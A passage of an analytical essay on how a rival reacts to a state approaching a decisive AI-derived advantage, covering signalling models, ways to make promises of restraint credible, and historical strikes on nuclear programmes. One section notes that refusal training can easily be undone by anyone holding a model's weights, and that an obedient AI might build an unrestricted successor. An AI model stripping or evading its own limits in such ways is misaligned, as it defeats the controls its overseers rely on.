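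The rule saves money, but it makes war no less likely than an ordinary sunk cost does, because the rival learns the same thing either way. Audience costs never make war less likely than the rule does, and they sometimes make it more likely. Very large audience costs can be dangerous for the opposite reason to small ones. Suppose rivals want the prize less, so that two-thirds of them would hold back if the holder were sure to fight. An unresolved holder that can create an audience cost above 1.02 will then lock itself into fighting, because the threat will probably work. If the threat fails, resolved and unresolved holders alike go to war. The overall chance of war is 33%, compared with 17% for sunk costs.

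### Keeping a secret from the rule

All of this depends on the holder obeying the rule after it learns its resolve. Sawada and colleagues suggest ensuring this through laws that government agencies would carry out, or through automated systems. They cite a partial precedent in DEFCON, the American scale of military alert levels, which ties planned and expensive measures to each level. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, staying on alert was using up large amounts of spare parts, but Defense Secretary Robert McNamara warned that the Russians would notice at once if the United States lowered its alert.

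But DEFCON levels respond to an outside threat, and officials choose the level. A rule about resolve has to respond to something only the government knows, because the rival can see a public fact for itself and needs no signal. Someone in the government then has to report that private fact, and an unresolved government has a strong reason to lie.

The example shows how strong the temptation to cheat is. When resolved holders are supposed to pay, an unresolved one gains 0.32 − 0.1 = 0.22 by falsely reporting that it is resolved. When unresolved holders are supposed to pay instead, it gains 0.42, because it also avoids paying the 0.1. The temptation is therefore greatest where the rule saves the most. Cheating is also harder to detect there, since the cheat only has to do nothing. With a one-in-ten chance of exposure, the penalty would have to be at least 4.2 to keep the holder honest, which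 is more than the prize is worth even to a resolved holder. A rival that expects cheating will ignore the cheap signal, and the holder will have to spend 0.32 again.

A law might still work where many officials would have to join in the lie, or where an independent body judges how much is at stake. It suits a secret technology poorly, because the holder's will to fight may depend on whether its weapon works, and perhaps only a few dozen people know the test results. The people who enforce the law cannot act on results they never see, and a holder that shared the results widely enough would risk losing the secret. Sawada and colleagues leave imperfect commitment to future research, but it is the normal case for a hidden programme.

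Automation does not solve the problem. An algorithm could order an exercise or fire off ammunition without a minister's approval, but it would still rely on the government for data about the government's own resolve. The rival would also have to believe that the published program was the one running.

Sawada and colleagues cite evidence from Schwartz and Horowitz's *Delegating Destruction* (2026) that people regard automated systems as a commitment. That evidence concerns machines that would carry out a threat, which is a way of tying hands, rather than machines that would report resolve. In the experiments, Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use a nuclear weapon if NATO strikes its forces. Among 800 British adults, those who read that a computer would launch the weapon automatically rated its use about 12 percentage points more likely than those who read that President Putin would decide.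 A second public sample also found the automated threat more credible. Among 117 British members of parliament, the estimate was about 39% either way, but automation made them about nine percentage points less likely to support a NATO strike.

Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. In a real crisis, that would be the hardest thing to establish. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that people still have to design and activate such a system, and may be able to override it. Even the Soviet Perimetr system would have passed the decision to an officer in a bunker after it detected a nuclear explosion and lost contact with the leadership.

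A rule that really removes human choice will also be triggered by mistakes. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, models an alliance that retaliates when enough of its members vote to do so. Suppose there are four members, each of which votes to retaliate 80% of the time after a real attack and 10% of the time after a false alarm. If one vote is enough, the alliance retaliates after almost every real attack, but also after 34% of false alarms. Requiring three votes cuts that to 0.4%, but leaves 18% of real attacks unanswered.

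## Whether the holder can credibly promise restraint

Deterrence needs a believable assurance as well as a threat. A rival has no reason to wait if it expects the holder to destroy it anyway once the technology works. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), by the political scientist Reid Pauly, examines this problem in the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme. Steps that make a threat more believable tend to weaken the promise that goes with it, a tension that *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* calls the assurance dilemma.

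Peaceful aims are also harder to signal than a will to fight. A resolved state can often find a signal that would hurt only a bluffer, but a peaceful state usually has to give up some of its own security, for example by building fewer weapons, and may not dare to. Yoder points out that this makes it easier for hostile states to pass for peaceful ones. Good conduct is ambiguous too, because a holder that leaves a disputed island alone may be peaceful or may simply not want the island. The rival learns little from it about what the holder would do on matters vital to the rival.

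### Why a dishonest holder can outbid an honest one

Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's signalling model to this problem. The holder is either *restrained*, with nothing to gain from dominating the rival, or *aggressive*, and only the holder knows which. The holder first chooses a signal. The rival sees it and either attacks or waits. If the rival waits, the holder acquires a decisive strategic advantage and then chooses whether to use it against the rival.

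Suppose the payoffs, before any cost of signalling, are as follows.

| Outcome | Restrained holder | Aggressive holder | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival attacks | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Rival waits, holder holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival waits, holder dominates | 0 | 100 | −100 |

Without a signal, the rival attacks if it sees more than a 10% chance that the holder is aggressive.

A restrained holder might try to prove its restraint by spending resources it cannot recover. For this to work, the rival would have to spare any holder that spent the required amount and attack any that did not. A restrained holder would then spend at most 10, because that is all it loses if the rival attacks. An aggressive holder would avoid the same loss and also get the chance to gain 100, so it would spend up to 110. It can therefore match whatever a restrained holder is willing to spend, and the rival cannot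 tell the two apart by their spending.

The result does not depend on these figures. If the holder loses *c* in a war and an aggressive holder gains *G* from domination, a restrained holder will sacrifice up to *c* to signal restraint and an aggressive one up to *G* + *c*, so the aggressive holder's limit is always higher. A signal that only aggressive holders sent would also fail, since they would stop sending it to avoid an attack.

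Sunk costs work as a signal of the will to fight, because a resolved holder values the prize more than a bluffer does and will spend more. They don't work as a signal of restraint, because a holder that plans to break its promise gains more from being believed than one that plans to keep it. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

### Making domination unprofitable

A penalty that the holder pays only if it dominates the rival can succeed where sunk costs fail. If the penalty is at least 100, even an aggressive holder no longer gains from domination. Both types of holder accept the penalty, because refusing it would provoke an attack and they would lose 10. The rival still doesn't know which type it faces, but this no longer matters because both hold back. A deposit that the holder recovers only by behaving well must also be at least 100.

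With a penalty of 60, an aggressive holder would still gain 40 by dominating. It would accept the penalty and break its promise later, so the rival would be no safer than before.

Tied hands can reveal the holder's type in one special case. An aggressive holder may fear leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because the rival could later build the same technology. If this fear makes holding back equivalent to a loss of at least 10, and the penalty for dominating is at least 110, an aggressive holder that agreed to the penalty would lose at least 10 whether it dominated or held back. It does no worse by refusing the penalty and fighting at once, so only restrained holders agree to it.

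The two types of holder now act differently, so the rival can tell them apart, but every aggressive holder ends up at war. If the fear amounts to a loss of only 4, a penalty of 104 makes both types hold back, and nobody fights. A rival that wants peace should therefore prefer a penalty that restrains every holder over one that identifies the aggressive ones.

### Reputation as a penalty

A holder that breaks its word may lose the trust of other states. Cebul and colleagues also tested whether a record of restraint makes promises more believable in their survey about an invented dispute with China. The 1,028 respondents advised on a crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers, and promised peaceful relations in return. Some read that China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam, while others read that it had pressed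 Vietnam for more after the deal.

The record of restraint raised belief in China's assurances by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. It did not weaken belief in China's threats, and it made respondents about 13% less willing to resist the demand. Military superiority lowered belief in China's assurances by only about 0.2 points and raised belief in its threats by about 0.4, so on balance respondents were less willing to resist a stronger China. This does little to help a holder that has yet to gain its superiority, because its rival can attack first.

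The experiment could not separate the effect of a broken promise from that of aggressive behaviour, because in the scenario where China broke its deal, it had also bullied Vietnam. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, kept the behaviour constant. He asked 1,515 American adults about a large military build-up by either China or Japan, and told half of them that it departed from an earlier commitment to peace. That information lowered belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, but belief in Japan's by only 0.16. A holder's rivals may therefore punish a broken promise more than its allies do.

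The penalty was also narrow, since respondents who heard about the broken commitment were about as willing as the others to work with the Chinese or Japanese government. The experiment did not test whether the prospect of losing trust makes a promise more believable. Evidence that voters punish their own leaders for breaking promises to stay out of a conflict is mixed. Takei notes that two earlier experiments found such punishment, but that he and a colleague could not replicate one of them.

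Nobody can convert a fall of 0.4 points into the model's units. But an ordinary loss of reputation seems unlikely to outweigh the gain from permanent dominance.

### Promises that outlive their conditions

The penalty also has to be large after the holder has gained its new power, because that is when it will be tempted to break its promise. Patell and Guest call this the *power-shift problem*. Suppose the holder deposits a tenth of its yearly output with a third party. If AI then makes its economy ten times larger, the deposit is worth only 1% of a year's output. Foreign disapproval also matters less once other states can do the holder little harm. Voters may not punish a leader who broke a promise to an enemy and won. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since an aggressor would lose the chance to lead the world through peaceful growth, but they doubt it would be enough to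 restrain the holder.

The holder's aims may also change (the *type-shift problem*). Muammar Gaddafi obtained American assurances against regime change before he dismantled Libya's early nuclear programme. In 2011, under a different president, the United States intervened militarily against his government. Cebul and colleagues say this arguably breached those assurances.

In the model, a rival that is certain the holder is restrained today will still attack if it sees more than a 10% chance that the holder will be aggressive by the time the technology is ready. Small risks can add up to more than 10%. If each new government has a 3% chance of being aggressive, the chance that at least one will be is about 9% after three changes of government and 11% after four.

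Patell and Guest argue that this drift can also undermine tied-hands commitments, but it does so only if the holder's gain from breaking them comes to exceed the penalty. A penalty of 100 that restrains a holder that was aggressive from the start also restrains one that becomes aggressive later, unless the new government values domination at more than 100. Reassurance that depends on the character of today's leaders is much more vulnerable to drift.

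### Diplomacy, appointments and laws

Diplomatic promises are easy to make, so an aggressive holder would make them too. Regular contact can still help. The rival can see whether officials describe the same aims year after year, each new government can renew the promise, and the holder may learn that the rival is considering an attack. The rival can't verify what officials will do with a degree of power they have never had, so it has to compare their words with their conduct.

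Appointing leaders with a record of respecting other states' sovereignty has the same weakness. A promise would also have to cover private companies. Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power, so a rival may not believe that a government has no control over what its companies build.

A law requiring the legislature's consent to a first strike would be easier to check, since the rival could read it. But the rival would have to confirm that the law covered the attack it feared. An American bill introduced in 2014 but never enacted defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. A strike with AI-derived weapons might fall outside that definition, because it could involve no troops and end within a day. Covert action leaves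 another gap, because in extraordinary circumstances the president can limit notice of it to eight members of Congress.

New oversight could even alarm the rival. If the Pentagon tightened its secrecy rules specifically for weapons derived from AI, the rival might conclude that such weapons were close.

### Limits built into AI systems

The holder could instead try to make domination impossible, which Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*. This would solve both the power-shift and type-shift problems, because a later government could not act on its new aims.

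One way to promise restraint is through the *model specification*, a document that sets out how a developer intends its AI system to behave. It could require the system to respect other states' sovereignty and refuse to help attack them. Publishing this would send a modest signal, but it would guarantee restraint only if the system always obeyed, which developers cannot yet ensure. Anyone with access to a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also easily undo the training that makes it refuse.

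The rival would therefore have to verify that the system refuses, that nobody has altered it since the test, and that the holder has no other powerful system. The last is the hardest, because it means ruling out secret data centres. The rival might also learn how to build such systems from any inspection close enough to verify these things.

Even an obedient system might help create a successor without the same limits. It might also do ordinary scientific research that led to new weapons, which the holder could then use without the AI. Preventing this would mean restricting much useful research. Developers would also have to make the limits persist through generations of AI systems, which would make mistakes in those limits harder to correct.

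Computer chips might enforce limits more reliably than training does. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would add a secure processor to AI chips that could prove what a chip had done or restrict what it could do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that such chips could block large training jobs unless several states approved them. They could also give another state irrevocable access to the holder's model. These uses would share power before any state became dominant, rather than restrain one that already was. The technology may take several years to develop.

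According to Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), states would have to check that the chip design contains no hidden weakness, that the factories follow it, that nobody tampers with the chips afterwards, and that the holder has no large stock of ordinary chips. To guard against hidden weaknesses, two rival blocs could each supply a processor, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed.

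Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished chips. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised chips, but only about a 10% chance of catching a batch of 100. Secretly training a powerful model would take many chips, so inspectors would have a good chance of catching it, but smuggling out a finished model might take only one compromised chip.

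According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), such hardware is secure enough if most actors, in most circumstances, would lose more than they gain by cheating. A holder on the verge of dominance is the most likely exception, because it has so much to gain.

### Deposits, defensive weapons and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also consider more speculative mechanisms, which they think the United States is very unlikely to accept today. In an *escrow*, the holder gives a third party something valuable and gets it back only if it keeps its promise. If the return date were fixed, the holder could recover its assets and attack the next day. The holder could instead keep many of its AI chips permanently in another country and use them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the holder attacked its rival.

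The rival would have to verify that the chips were there and that the holder did not have enough others at home. It would also have to judge whether the host would dare to punish a state that might soon be able to crush the host as well. The holder could try to recapture the chips, but it would then have to attack the host and the rival at the same time. Even a temporary escrow could help by giving the rival time to catch up or negotiate.

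*Active shields* are weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. A missile might disable itself if it crossed a border, or a weapon might fire only after detecting an enemy attack. Nuclear weapons already have locks that stop individuals from using them without authorisation, but an active shield would have to restrain the government that owned it.

The rival would have to confirm that nobody could remove the limits and that the holder had few weapons without them. The limits would also have to resist deception from both sides. The holder might fake an attack to release its weapons, and the rival might disguise a real one to keep them locked. Each side would therefore favour rules that it secretly knew how to cheat. A geographical limit would be easier to agree on, because a machine can determine its location more easily than it can determine who started a war.

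With *automatic degradation*, a first strike by the holder would trigger the loss of its own assets, for example by cutting power to important military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a political equivalent. If a party reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

If the holder backs its promise with a mechanism that strips it of assets after a first strike, the rival would have to verify that the mechanism could detect such a strike, that the holder could not disable it, and that the holder had not built replacements for the assets it would lose. The holder would want proof that the rival could not trigger the mechanism by faking a strike. The ability to cancel the penalty would protect the holder from false alarms, but it would also let an aggressive holder strike first and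 avoid the penalty.

### How much reassurance is enough

A rival certain that the holder would gain a decisive advantage and abuse it would be very hard to reassure. With the payoffs above, it would have to be at least 90% sure that the safeguards would hold. Patell and Guest think less certain governments are more realistic, and these would need less assurance. A rival that saw a 20% chance of domination would need to be only 50% sure of the safeguards, because that would halve the danger to 10%. The government that put the danger at one in eight would need to be only 20% sure.

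Partial penalties can also help if the rival does not know how much the holder would gain from domination. Suppose the rival sees a 12% chance that the holder is aggressive, and an aggressive holder is equally likely to gain 50 or 150 from domination. A penalty of 60 deters only the holder that would gain 50, but this cuts the chance of aggression to 6%, which is low enough that the rival no longer attacks.

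Patell and Guest recommend combining several imperfect measures. If each removed a fifth of the remaining risk, four would reduce a 20% risk to about 8%. But this assumes the measures fail independently, and a single secret data centre could defeat several at once. The promise may not have to last forever, since a rival that expects to catch up needs protection only until it does.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human abilities) against them. They write that American promises of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. They prefer inspections backed by threats of sabotage.

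Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right about Russia, but their example concerns only words. A government that dismissed a speech might give more weight to a large deposit or to hardware it had helped design. Patell and Guest also object that Hendrycks and Khoja do not consider whether a state could build trust deliberately. The two sides disagree less about the hardest case, because Patell and Guest accept that a fully convincing promise there might require technical breakthroughs.

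Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes and visibly restrain their use of new capabilities. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough. He is more hopeful than Hendrycks and Khoja largely because he expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, without a single moment at which one side could impose its will.

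In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested in a laboratory whether distrustful players can build trust. They used a model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd in which two players choose twice whether to cooperate. Benign players like mutual cooperation best, while hostile ones would rather exploit a player who cooperates. Cooperating in the first round proves good intentions if the stakes are high enough to tempt a hostile player to cheat immediately but low enough for a benign player to risk cooperating.

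In Kydd's model such a range always exists, but it depends on how much the players trust each other at the start. With the payoffs Yoder and Haynes use to illustrate the model, if each player sees a 20% chance that the other is benign, the first round has to be worth between 40% and 67% of the second. If the chance is 10%, the range narrows to between 20% and 25%.

Benign players in the laboratory did identify each other best when the first-round stakes were in the middle range. But they cooperated much less often than the model predicts, and low initial trust was a greater obstacle than predicted. Even the most credible signals left considerable doubt. These results are evidence against the claim that adversaries can never build trust, but they also suggest that governments that already expect the worst of each other would find it hard to do so.

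A sudden decisive advantage makes Kydd's method harder to use. An aggressive holder gives up little by behaving well before it gains the advantage, because it can take nearly everything it wants afterwards. If the technology arrived in stages, as Mazarr expects, each stage could give the holder a real opportunity to exploit its rival, and declining that opportunity would be better evidence of restraint.

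## What states did when a rival was building nuclear weapons

Since 1945, several governments have had to choose between attacking a rival's nuclear programme and tolerating it. Historians can now read some of what those governments knew and feared at the time. This historical record is the best available test of the models.

### Attacks made and attacks considered

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Kreps counted a strike as seriously considered if a leader authorised one that never took place, a government asked another to help with one, or a leader or cabinet-level official argued for one in private. They then used statistical analysis to find what made such cases more likely.

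Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack a rival's nuclear programme if the two had a violent conflict in the past, if the rival's government was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policies conflicted. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to hold attackers back. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for past conflict, which confirms the calculation but doesn't test the argument.

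States have rarely attacked a rival's nuclear facilities. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts a little more than a dozen attacks since 1941, most of them in wars already under way. British commandos and Allied bombers attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, count two peacetime strikes, Israel's on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007.

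Other governments considered attacking nuclear facilities but did not do so. In the 1980s Indira Gandhi approved a plan to destroy Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant, but the United States did not encourage the idea. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's facilities and signed an agreement instead.

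These decisions fit poorly with the finding that retaliation and condemnation do not matter. Fuhrmann himself writes that the United States did not attack Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because it thought the military consequences would be too severe, and that India held back partly for fear of condemnation. The mismatch may arise because the dataset includes strikes that governments only considered as well as those they carried out. A government may discuss a strike and then decide against it for fear of retaliation.

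### How close the programme seems

The 2016 model by Bas and Coe divides a nuclear weapons programme into two stages. In the early stage, the state building the weapons still lacks something essential, such as a working reactor. In the late stage, it may succeed in any year, so its rival attacks as soon as it learns that the programme has reached this stage. In many years the rival learns nothing, and its suspicion grows.

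Suppose an early-stage programme has a 20% chance each year of reaching the late stage, a late-stage programme has a 10% chance each year of producing a weapon, and the rival would notice a weapon at once. If the rival last knew the programme was at the early stage, then after one year without news it will estimate an 18% chance that the programme has reached the late stage. The estimate rises to 43% after three years and 59% after five. The rival may eventually attack without proof, and the war is a mistake if the programme is still at the early stage. If the yearly chances are instead 10% and 30% respectively, the estimate never exceeds 26%, because a programme that had reached the late stage would probably have produced a weapon by now.

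Better intelligence does not always help the rival. In the first set of figures, if the rival attacks only when it has proof, raising its yearly chance of learning the programme's stage from 10% to 50% cuts the holder's chance of ever getting the bomb from 53% to 18%. But if the rival would attack after a single year without news, the same improvement raises the holder's chance from 2.2% to 3.3%. This is because the rival waits another year each time it learns that the programme is still at an early stage, and the holder occasionally finishes in that year.

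The model implies that attacks should come when a programme seems nearly finished. To test this, Bas and Coe classed a programme as near success when American intelligence thought it might produce a weapon within four years. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, the chance of an attack was about 6% for those programmes and 1.9% for the others, and serious consideration of an attack was more than fourteen times as likely for programmes near success. If both percentages come from the 219 cases the review reports in the dataset, they rest on about a dozen attacks at most, so the result for serious consideration deserves more weight.

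The two peacetime strikes, on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, do not fit the prediction. Bas and Coe classify both countries as far from building a bomb before the strikes, since neither had finished the reactor it needed to make the plutonium.

In a later paper, Bas and Coe find that deals to stop a nuclear programme are most likely when it is rudimentary or nearly finished. A late deal has to offer the state building the weapons more, so a state that expects one will refuse an early deal and keep building.

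### The United States and the Soviet bomb, 1945–49

The United States revealed its atomic bomb in 1945 by using it. On 24 July President Truman had told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, though Stalin already knew of the project from his spies. The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August removed any doubt about the American capability and made the Soviet programme urgent. On 12 August the American government published the Smyth Report, which explained in general terms how its scientists had made the bomb. On 20 August Stalin set up a special committee to build a Soviet one.

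The United States expected the Soviet Union's secret programme to take longer than it did to produce a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) still gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

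Bas and Coe's earlier model attributes American restraint to this error, but an attack would have been unattractive even if the Americans had known the right date. American planners knew little about where the Soviet plants were. The United States had roughly 13 bombs in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not by themselves force a surrender or seriously weaken the Soviet army's ability to advance into Western Europe. In the earlier threshold, the chance of ending the programme (*s*) was low and the cost of attacking (*C*) would have been another world war.

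The monopoly had also achieved less than the United States had hoped. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, when only the United States had the bomb. Losing the monopoly may therefore have seemed less serious than the weapon's destructive power suggests.

### The United States and China, 1963–64

The Chinese programme was a much easier target, and President Kennedy seriously considered attacking it. His officials discussed striking the plants with tactical nuclear weapons and sending in saboteurs from Taiwan, according to Fuhrmann. Kennedy feared that China's form of government and ideological fervour would make it more aggressive once it had the bomb. In July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow sound out Khrushchev about joint action, but Khrushchev was not interested.

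The Johnson administration had much the same facts but interpreted them differently. In April 1964 a State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not matter enough to justify great political damage or high military risks. China would have a few weapons and no means of reaching the United States with them, while the United States had thousands. On 15 September Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack its nuclear plants without provocation. China tested one on 16 October.

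Intelligence estimates again put the first test too late. In August the American agencies could see that the test site was nearly ready, but they did not expect a test before the end of the year because they thought China was short of plutonium. The Chinese bomb used enriched uranium, so a strike on the plant that the Americans believed was China's source of plutonium would have missed the material that went into the first bomb.

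Kennedy died before he had to decide, so nobody can say whether he would have attacked. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations differed mainly in their estimates of the loss from a Chinese bomb, which is *V* in the threshold rule, and satellite imagery could not show which estimate was right.

### Israel and Iraq, 1981

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the larger of two French-supplied reactors at Osirak, near Baghdad, before it began operating. The attack took less than two minutes and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel lost nobody.

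Israel had good evidence that Iraq wanted a bomb. In 1975 Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, had publicly called the purchase of the reactors the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Israel had already tried sabotage in April 1979, when its agents blew up the reactor cores at a French plant near Toulon. That December Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*.

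It was much less clear how soon the reactor could have supplied a bomb. Israel estimated that it could make about 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, the French 4, the Iraqis 2 and the CIA 1. At those rates, Iraq would have needed between eight months and five years to make 5 kilograms, the minimum for even an advanced design. Shortly after the raid, the US Congressional Research Service thought 10 to 30 years more likely. All these figures assume that Iraq could have evaded inspection. Israel acted on its own estimate, the most alarming of them, and its prime minister, Menachem Begin, said afterwards that Saddam's bombs would have meant another Holocaust.

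Military conditions favoured an attack because Iraq had one crucial facility and, being at war with Iran, could do little to hit back. The Israeli government also argued that bombing the reactor once it was running would spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. A physicist who visited the ruins in 1982 rejected that claim, but if Israeli leaders believed it, their deadline was the reactor's start-up rather than the completion of a weapon. This would explain why Israel struck a programme that Bas and Coe classify as far from success.

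### Did the raid slow Iraq down?

In the usual account, the raid kept Saddam from having a bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak estimated that it delayed the bomb by up to 15 years. Dick Cheney, the American defense secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the pilots for making his job easier.

Reiter argues that the raid did not substantially delay Iraq, because the reactor was a poor route to a bomb. It was designed for research rather than plutonium production, and France planned to supply a fuel even less suited to producing plutonium. French technicians worked at the site and reported daily. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool, and would have used far more fuel than normal research. France would have noticed and could have cut off the fuel supply.

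Some specialists disagreed. Roger Richter, a former official of the agency that runs the inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), thought the inspections would have failed. Iraq had kept inspectors away for several months in 1980, and it could have covered the cameras by imposing a wartime blackout. The Iraqi physicist Khidhir Hamza claimed in 1998 that Iraq had expected to fool the inspectors, but in 2003 he conceded that cheating with that reactor would have been difficult.

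After the raid, Saddam put more resources into the programme and hid it. Iraq switched to enriching uranium, which needed no French reactor, and by 1991 it was close to being able to build a weapon. Bas and Coe assume in their data that it would have got one without the Gulf War. Fuhrmann and Kreps point out that the raid also had a benefit, because France, Iraq's most important supplier, refused to help the programme again.

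The disagreement is about what Iraq would have done without the raid. If inspectors would have blocked the plutonium route anyway, Israel destroyed something of little military use and gave Saddam a reason to hide his next attempt. If Saddam would have started a secret enrichment programme anyway, the raid at least removed one of two routes. His order of December 1979 and the war with Iran both came before the raid, so it cannot account for all of his later determination. Reiter's argument that the raid gained little time is still strong, because it rests on the physics of the reactor and the number of foreigners around it. His suggestion that the raid hastened the programme is weaker, because it requires knowing how hard Saddam would have tried otherwise.

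### Israel and Syria, 2007

Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, with North Korean help and without telling the IAEA. American intelligence identified the site in 2005. In 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it.

Bush wrote later that the air force could destroy the target, "no sweat". But he refused because he expected severe political repercussions from bombing a sovereign country without warning or a public justification. His intelligence agencies were also sure the building was a reactor but had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, since they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. Israel attacked on its own that September. Schram reports that it used a cyberattack to disable Syrian air defences, a capability Syria probably did not know about.

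The United States and Israel were allies, but they chose differently about the same building. A Syrian bomb would have been a serious regional problem for the United States, while Israel, which had fought Syria in several wars, regarded it as a threat to its existence. The difference supports Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding about past conflict, and it means that knowledge of the programme alone would not have predicted an attack.

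Israel kept quiet about the raid, which spared President Assad a public humiliation he might have felt obliged to avenge. He did not retaliate, and his officials bulldozed the ruins before inspectors could see them. Few governments condemned Israel. Syria never rebuilt the reactor, but from 2011 it was in a civil war, so the raid's long-term effect is as hard to isolate as Osirak's. The raid still looks like the clearest success among these attacks, because Syria had only one reactor and relied on foreign help to build it.

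### Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025–26

In January 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps used their data to judge whether Israel or the United States would bomb Iran. They thought an attack was less likely than the press implied, because neither country had fought a war with Iran. They also thought an attack was unlikely to work, since Iran had spread its programme over many sites, might have secret ones, and had the engineers to rebuild.

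Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June by bombing the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The forecast had not ruled out an attack, and the condition behind it had changed when Iran and Israel struck each other's territory directly in April and October 2024. Those exchanges had also weakened Iran's air defences, and Israel had badly damaged Hezbollah, Iran's main ally in Lebanon, so an attacker could expect fewer losses and weaker retaliation.

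The attackers knew much more about Iran's declared plants than about its intentions. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not building a weapon. Israel argued that Iran was already so close to one that it would be too late to act once Iran decided to build it. Iran retaliated by firing hundreds of missiles at Israel and launching a smaller attack on an American base in Qatar, but the first campaign ended after 12 days.

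The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that were known to be operating. Their effect on Iran's ability to make a bomb is less clear, because inspectors have not seen the bombed sites since. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported on 19 November that the uranium Iran had already enriched, some of it close to weapons grade, remained unaccounted for. The IAEA's last estimate, from the day the bombing began, was 440.9 kilograms, which by the agency's own measure would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The agency cannot establish how much there is now or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

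Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing started. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network at Isfahan that the attackers also bombed.

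Official estimates of the delay varied. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put it at months, but in July 2025 the Pentagon said it was closer to two years. In the earlier example, which set the feared loss at 100, a two-year delay justified an attack only if the rival saw more than a 53% chance that the holder would get the weapon and use it to cause that loss. If Israel put the loss at 1,000, the threshold would be about 5%.

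The respite after the first campaign lasted only eight months. A new war began on 28 February 2026 and also hit nuclear facilities, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* notes. In the quarter before the November 2026 board meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

On current evidence, the 2025 strikes greatly reduced Iran's known capacity to enrich uranium, but outsiders also lost most of their knowledge of what remained. In Bas and Coe's model, each period without news makes the proliferator's rival more suspicious. A second attack within a year fits this pattern, though suspicion about the nuclear programme may not have been the main cause of the second war. Fuhrmann and Kreps were right about the hidden sites but too pessimistic about how much bombing could damage the known ones.

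### Where the models succeed and fail

| Holder | What the rival knew | Shift the rival expected | What an attack could achieve | Retaliation the rival feared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Little about sites, wrong date | Large | Little without a world war | Invasion of Western Europe |
| China, 1963–64 | Several sites, wrong bomb material | Disputed in Washington | A delay | A wider war in Asia |
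| Iraq, 1981 | One reactor, disputed output | A threat to Israel's survival | Loss of the reactor | Little |
| Syria, 2007 | One reactor | A threat to Israel's survival | Loss of the reactor | War with Syria |
| Iran, 2025 | Main plants, but not all sites or any decision to build | A threat to Israel's survival | Loss of the known plants | Missile attacks |

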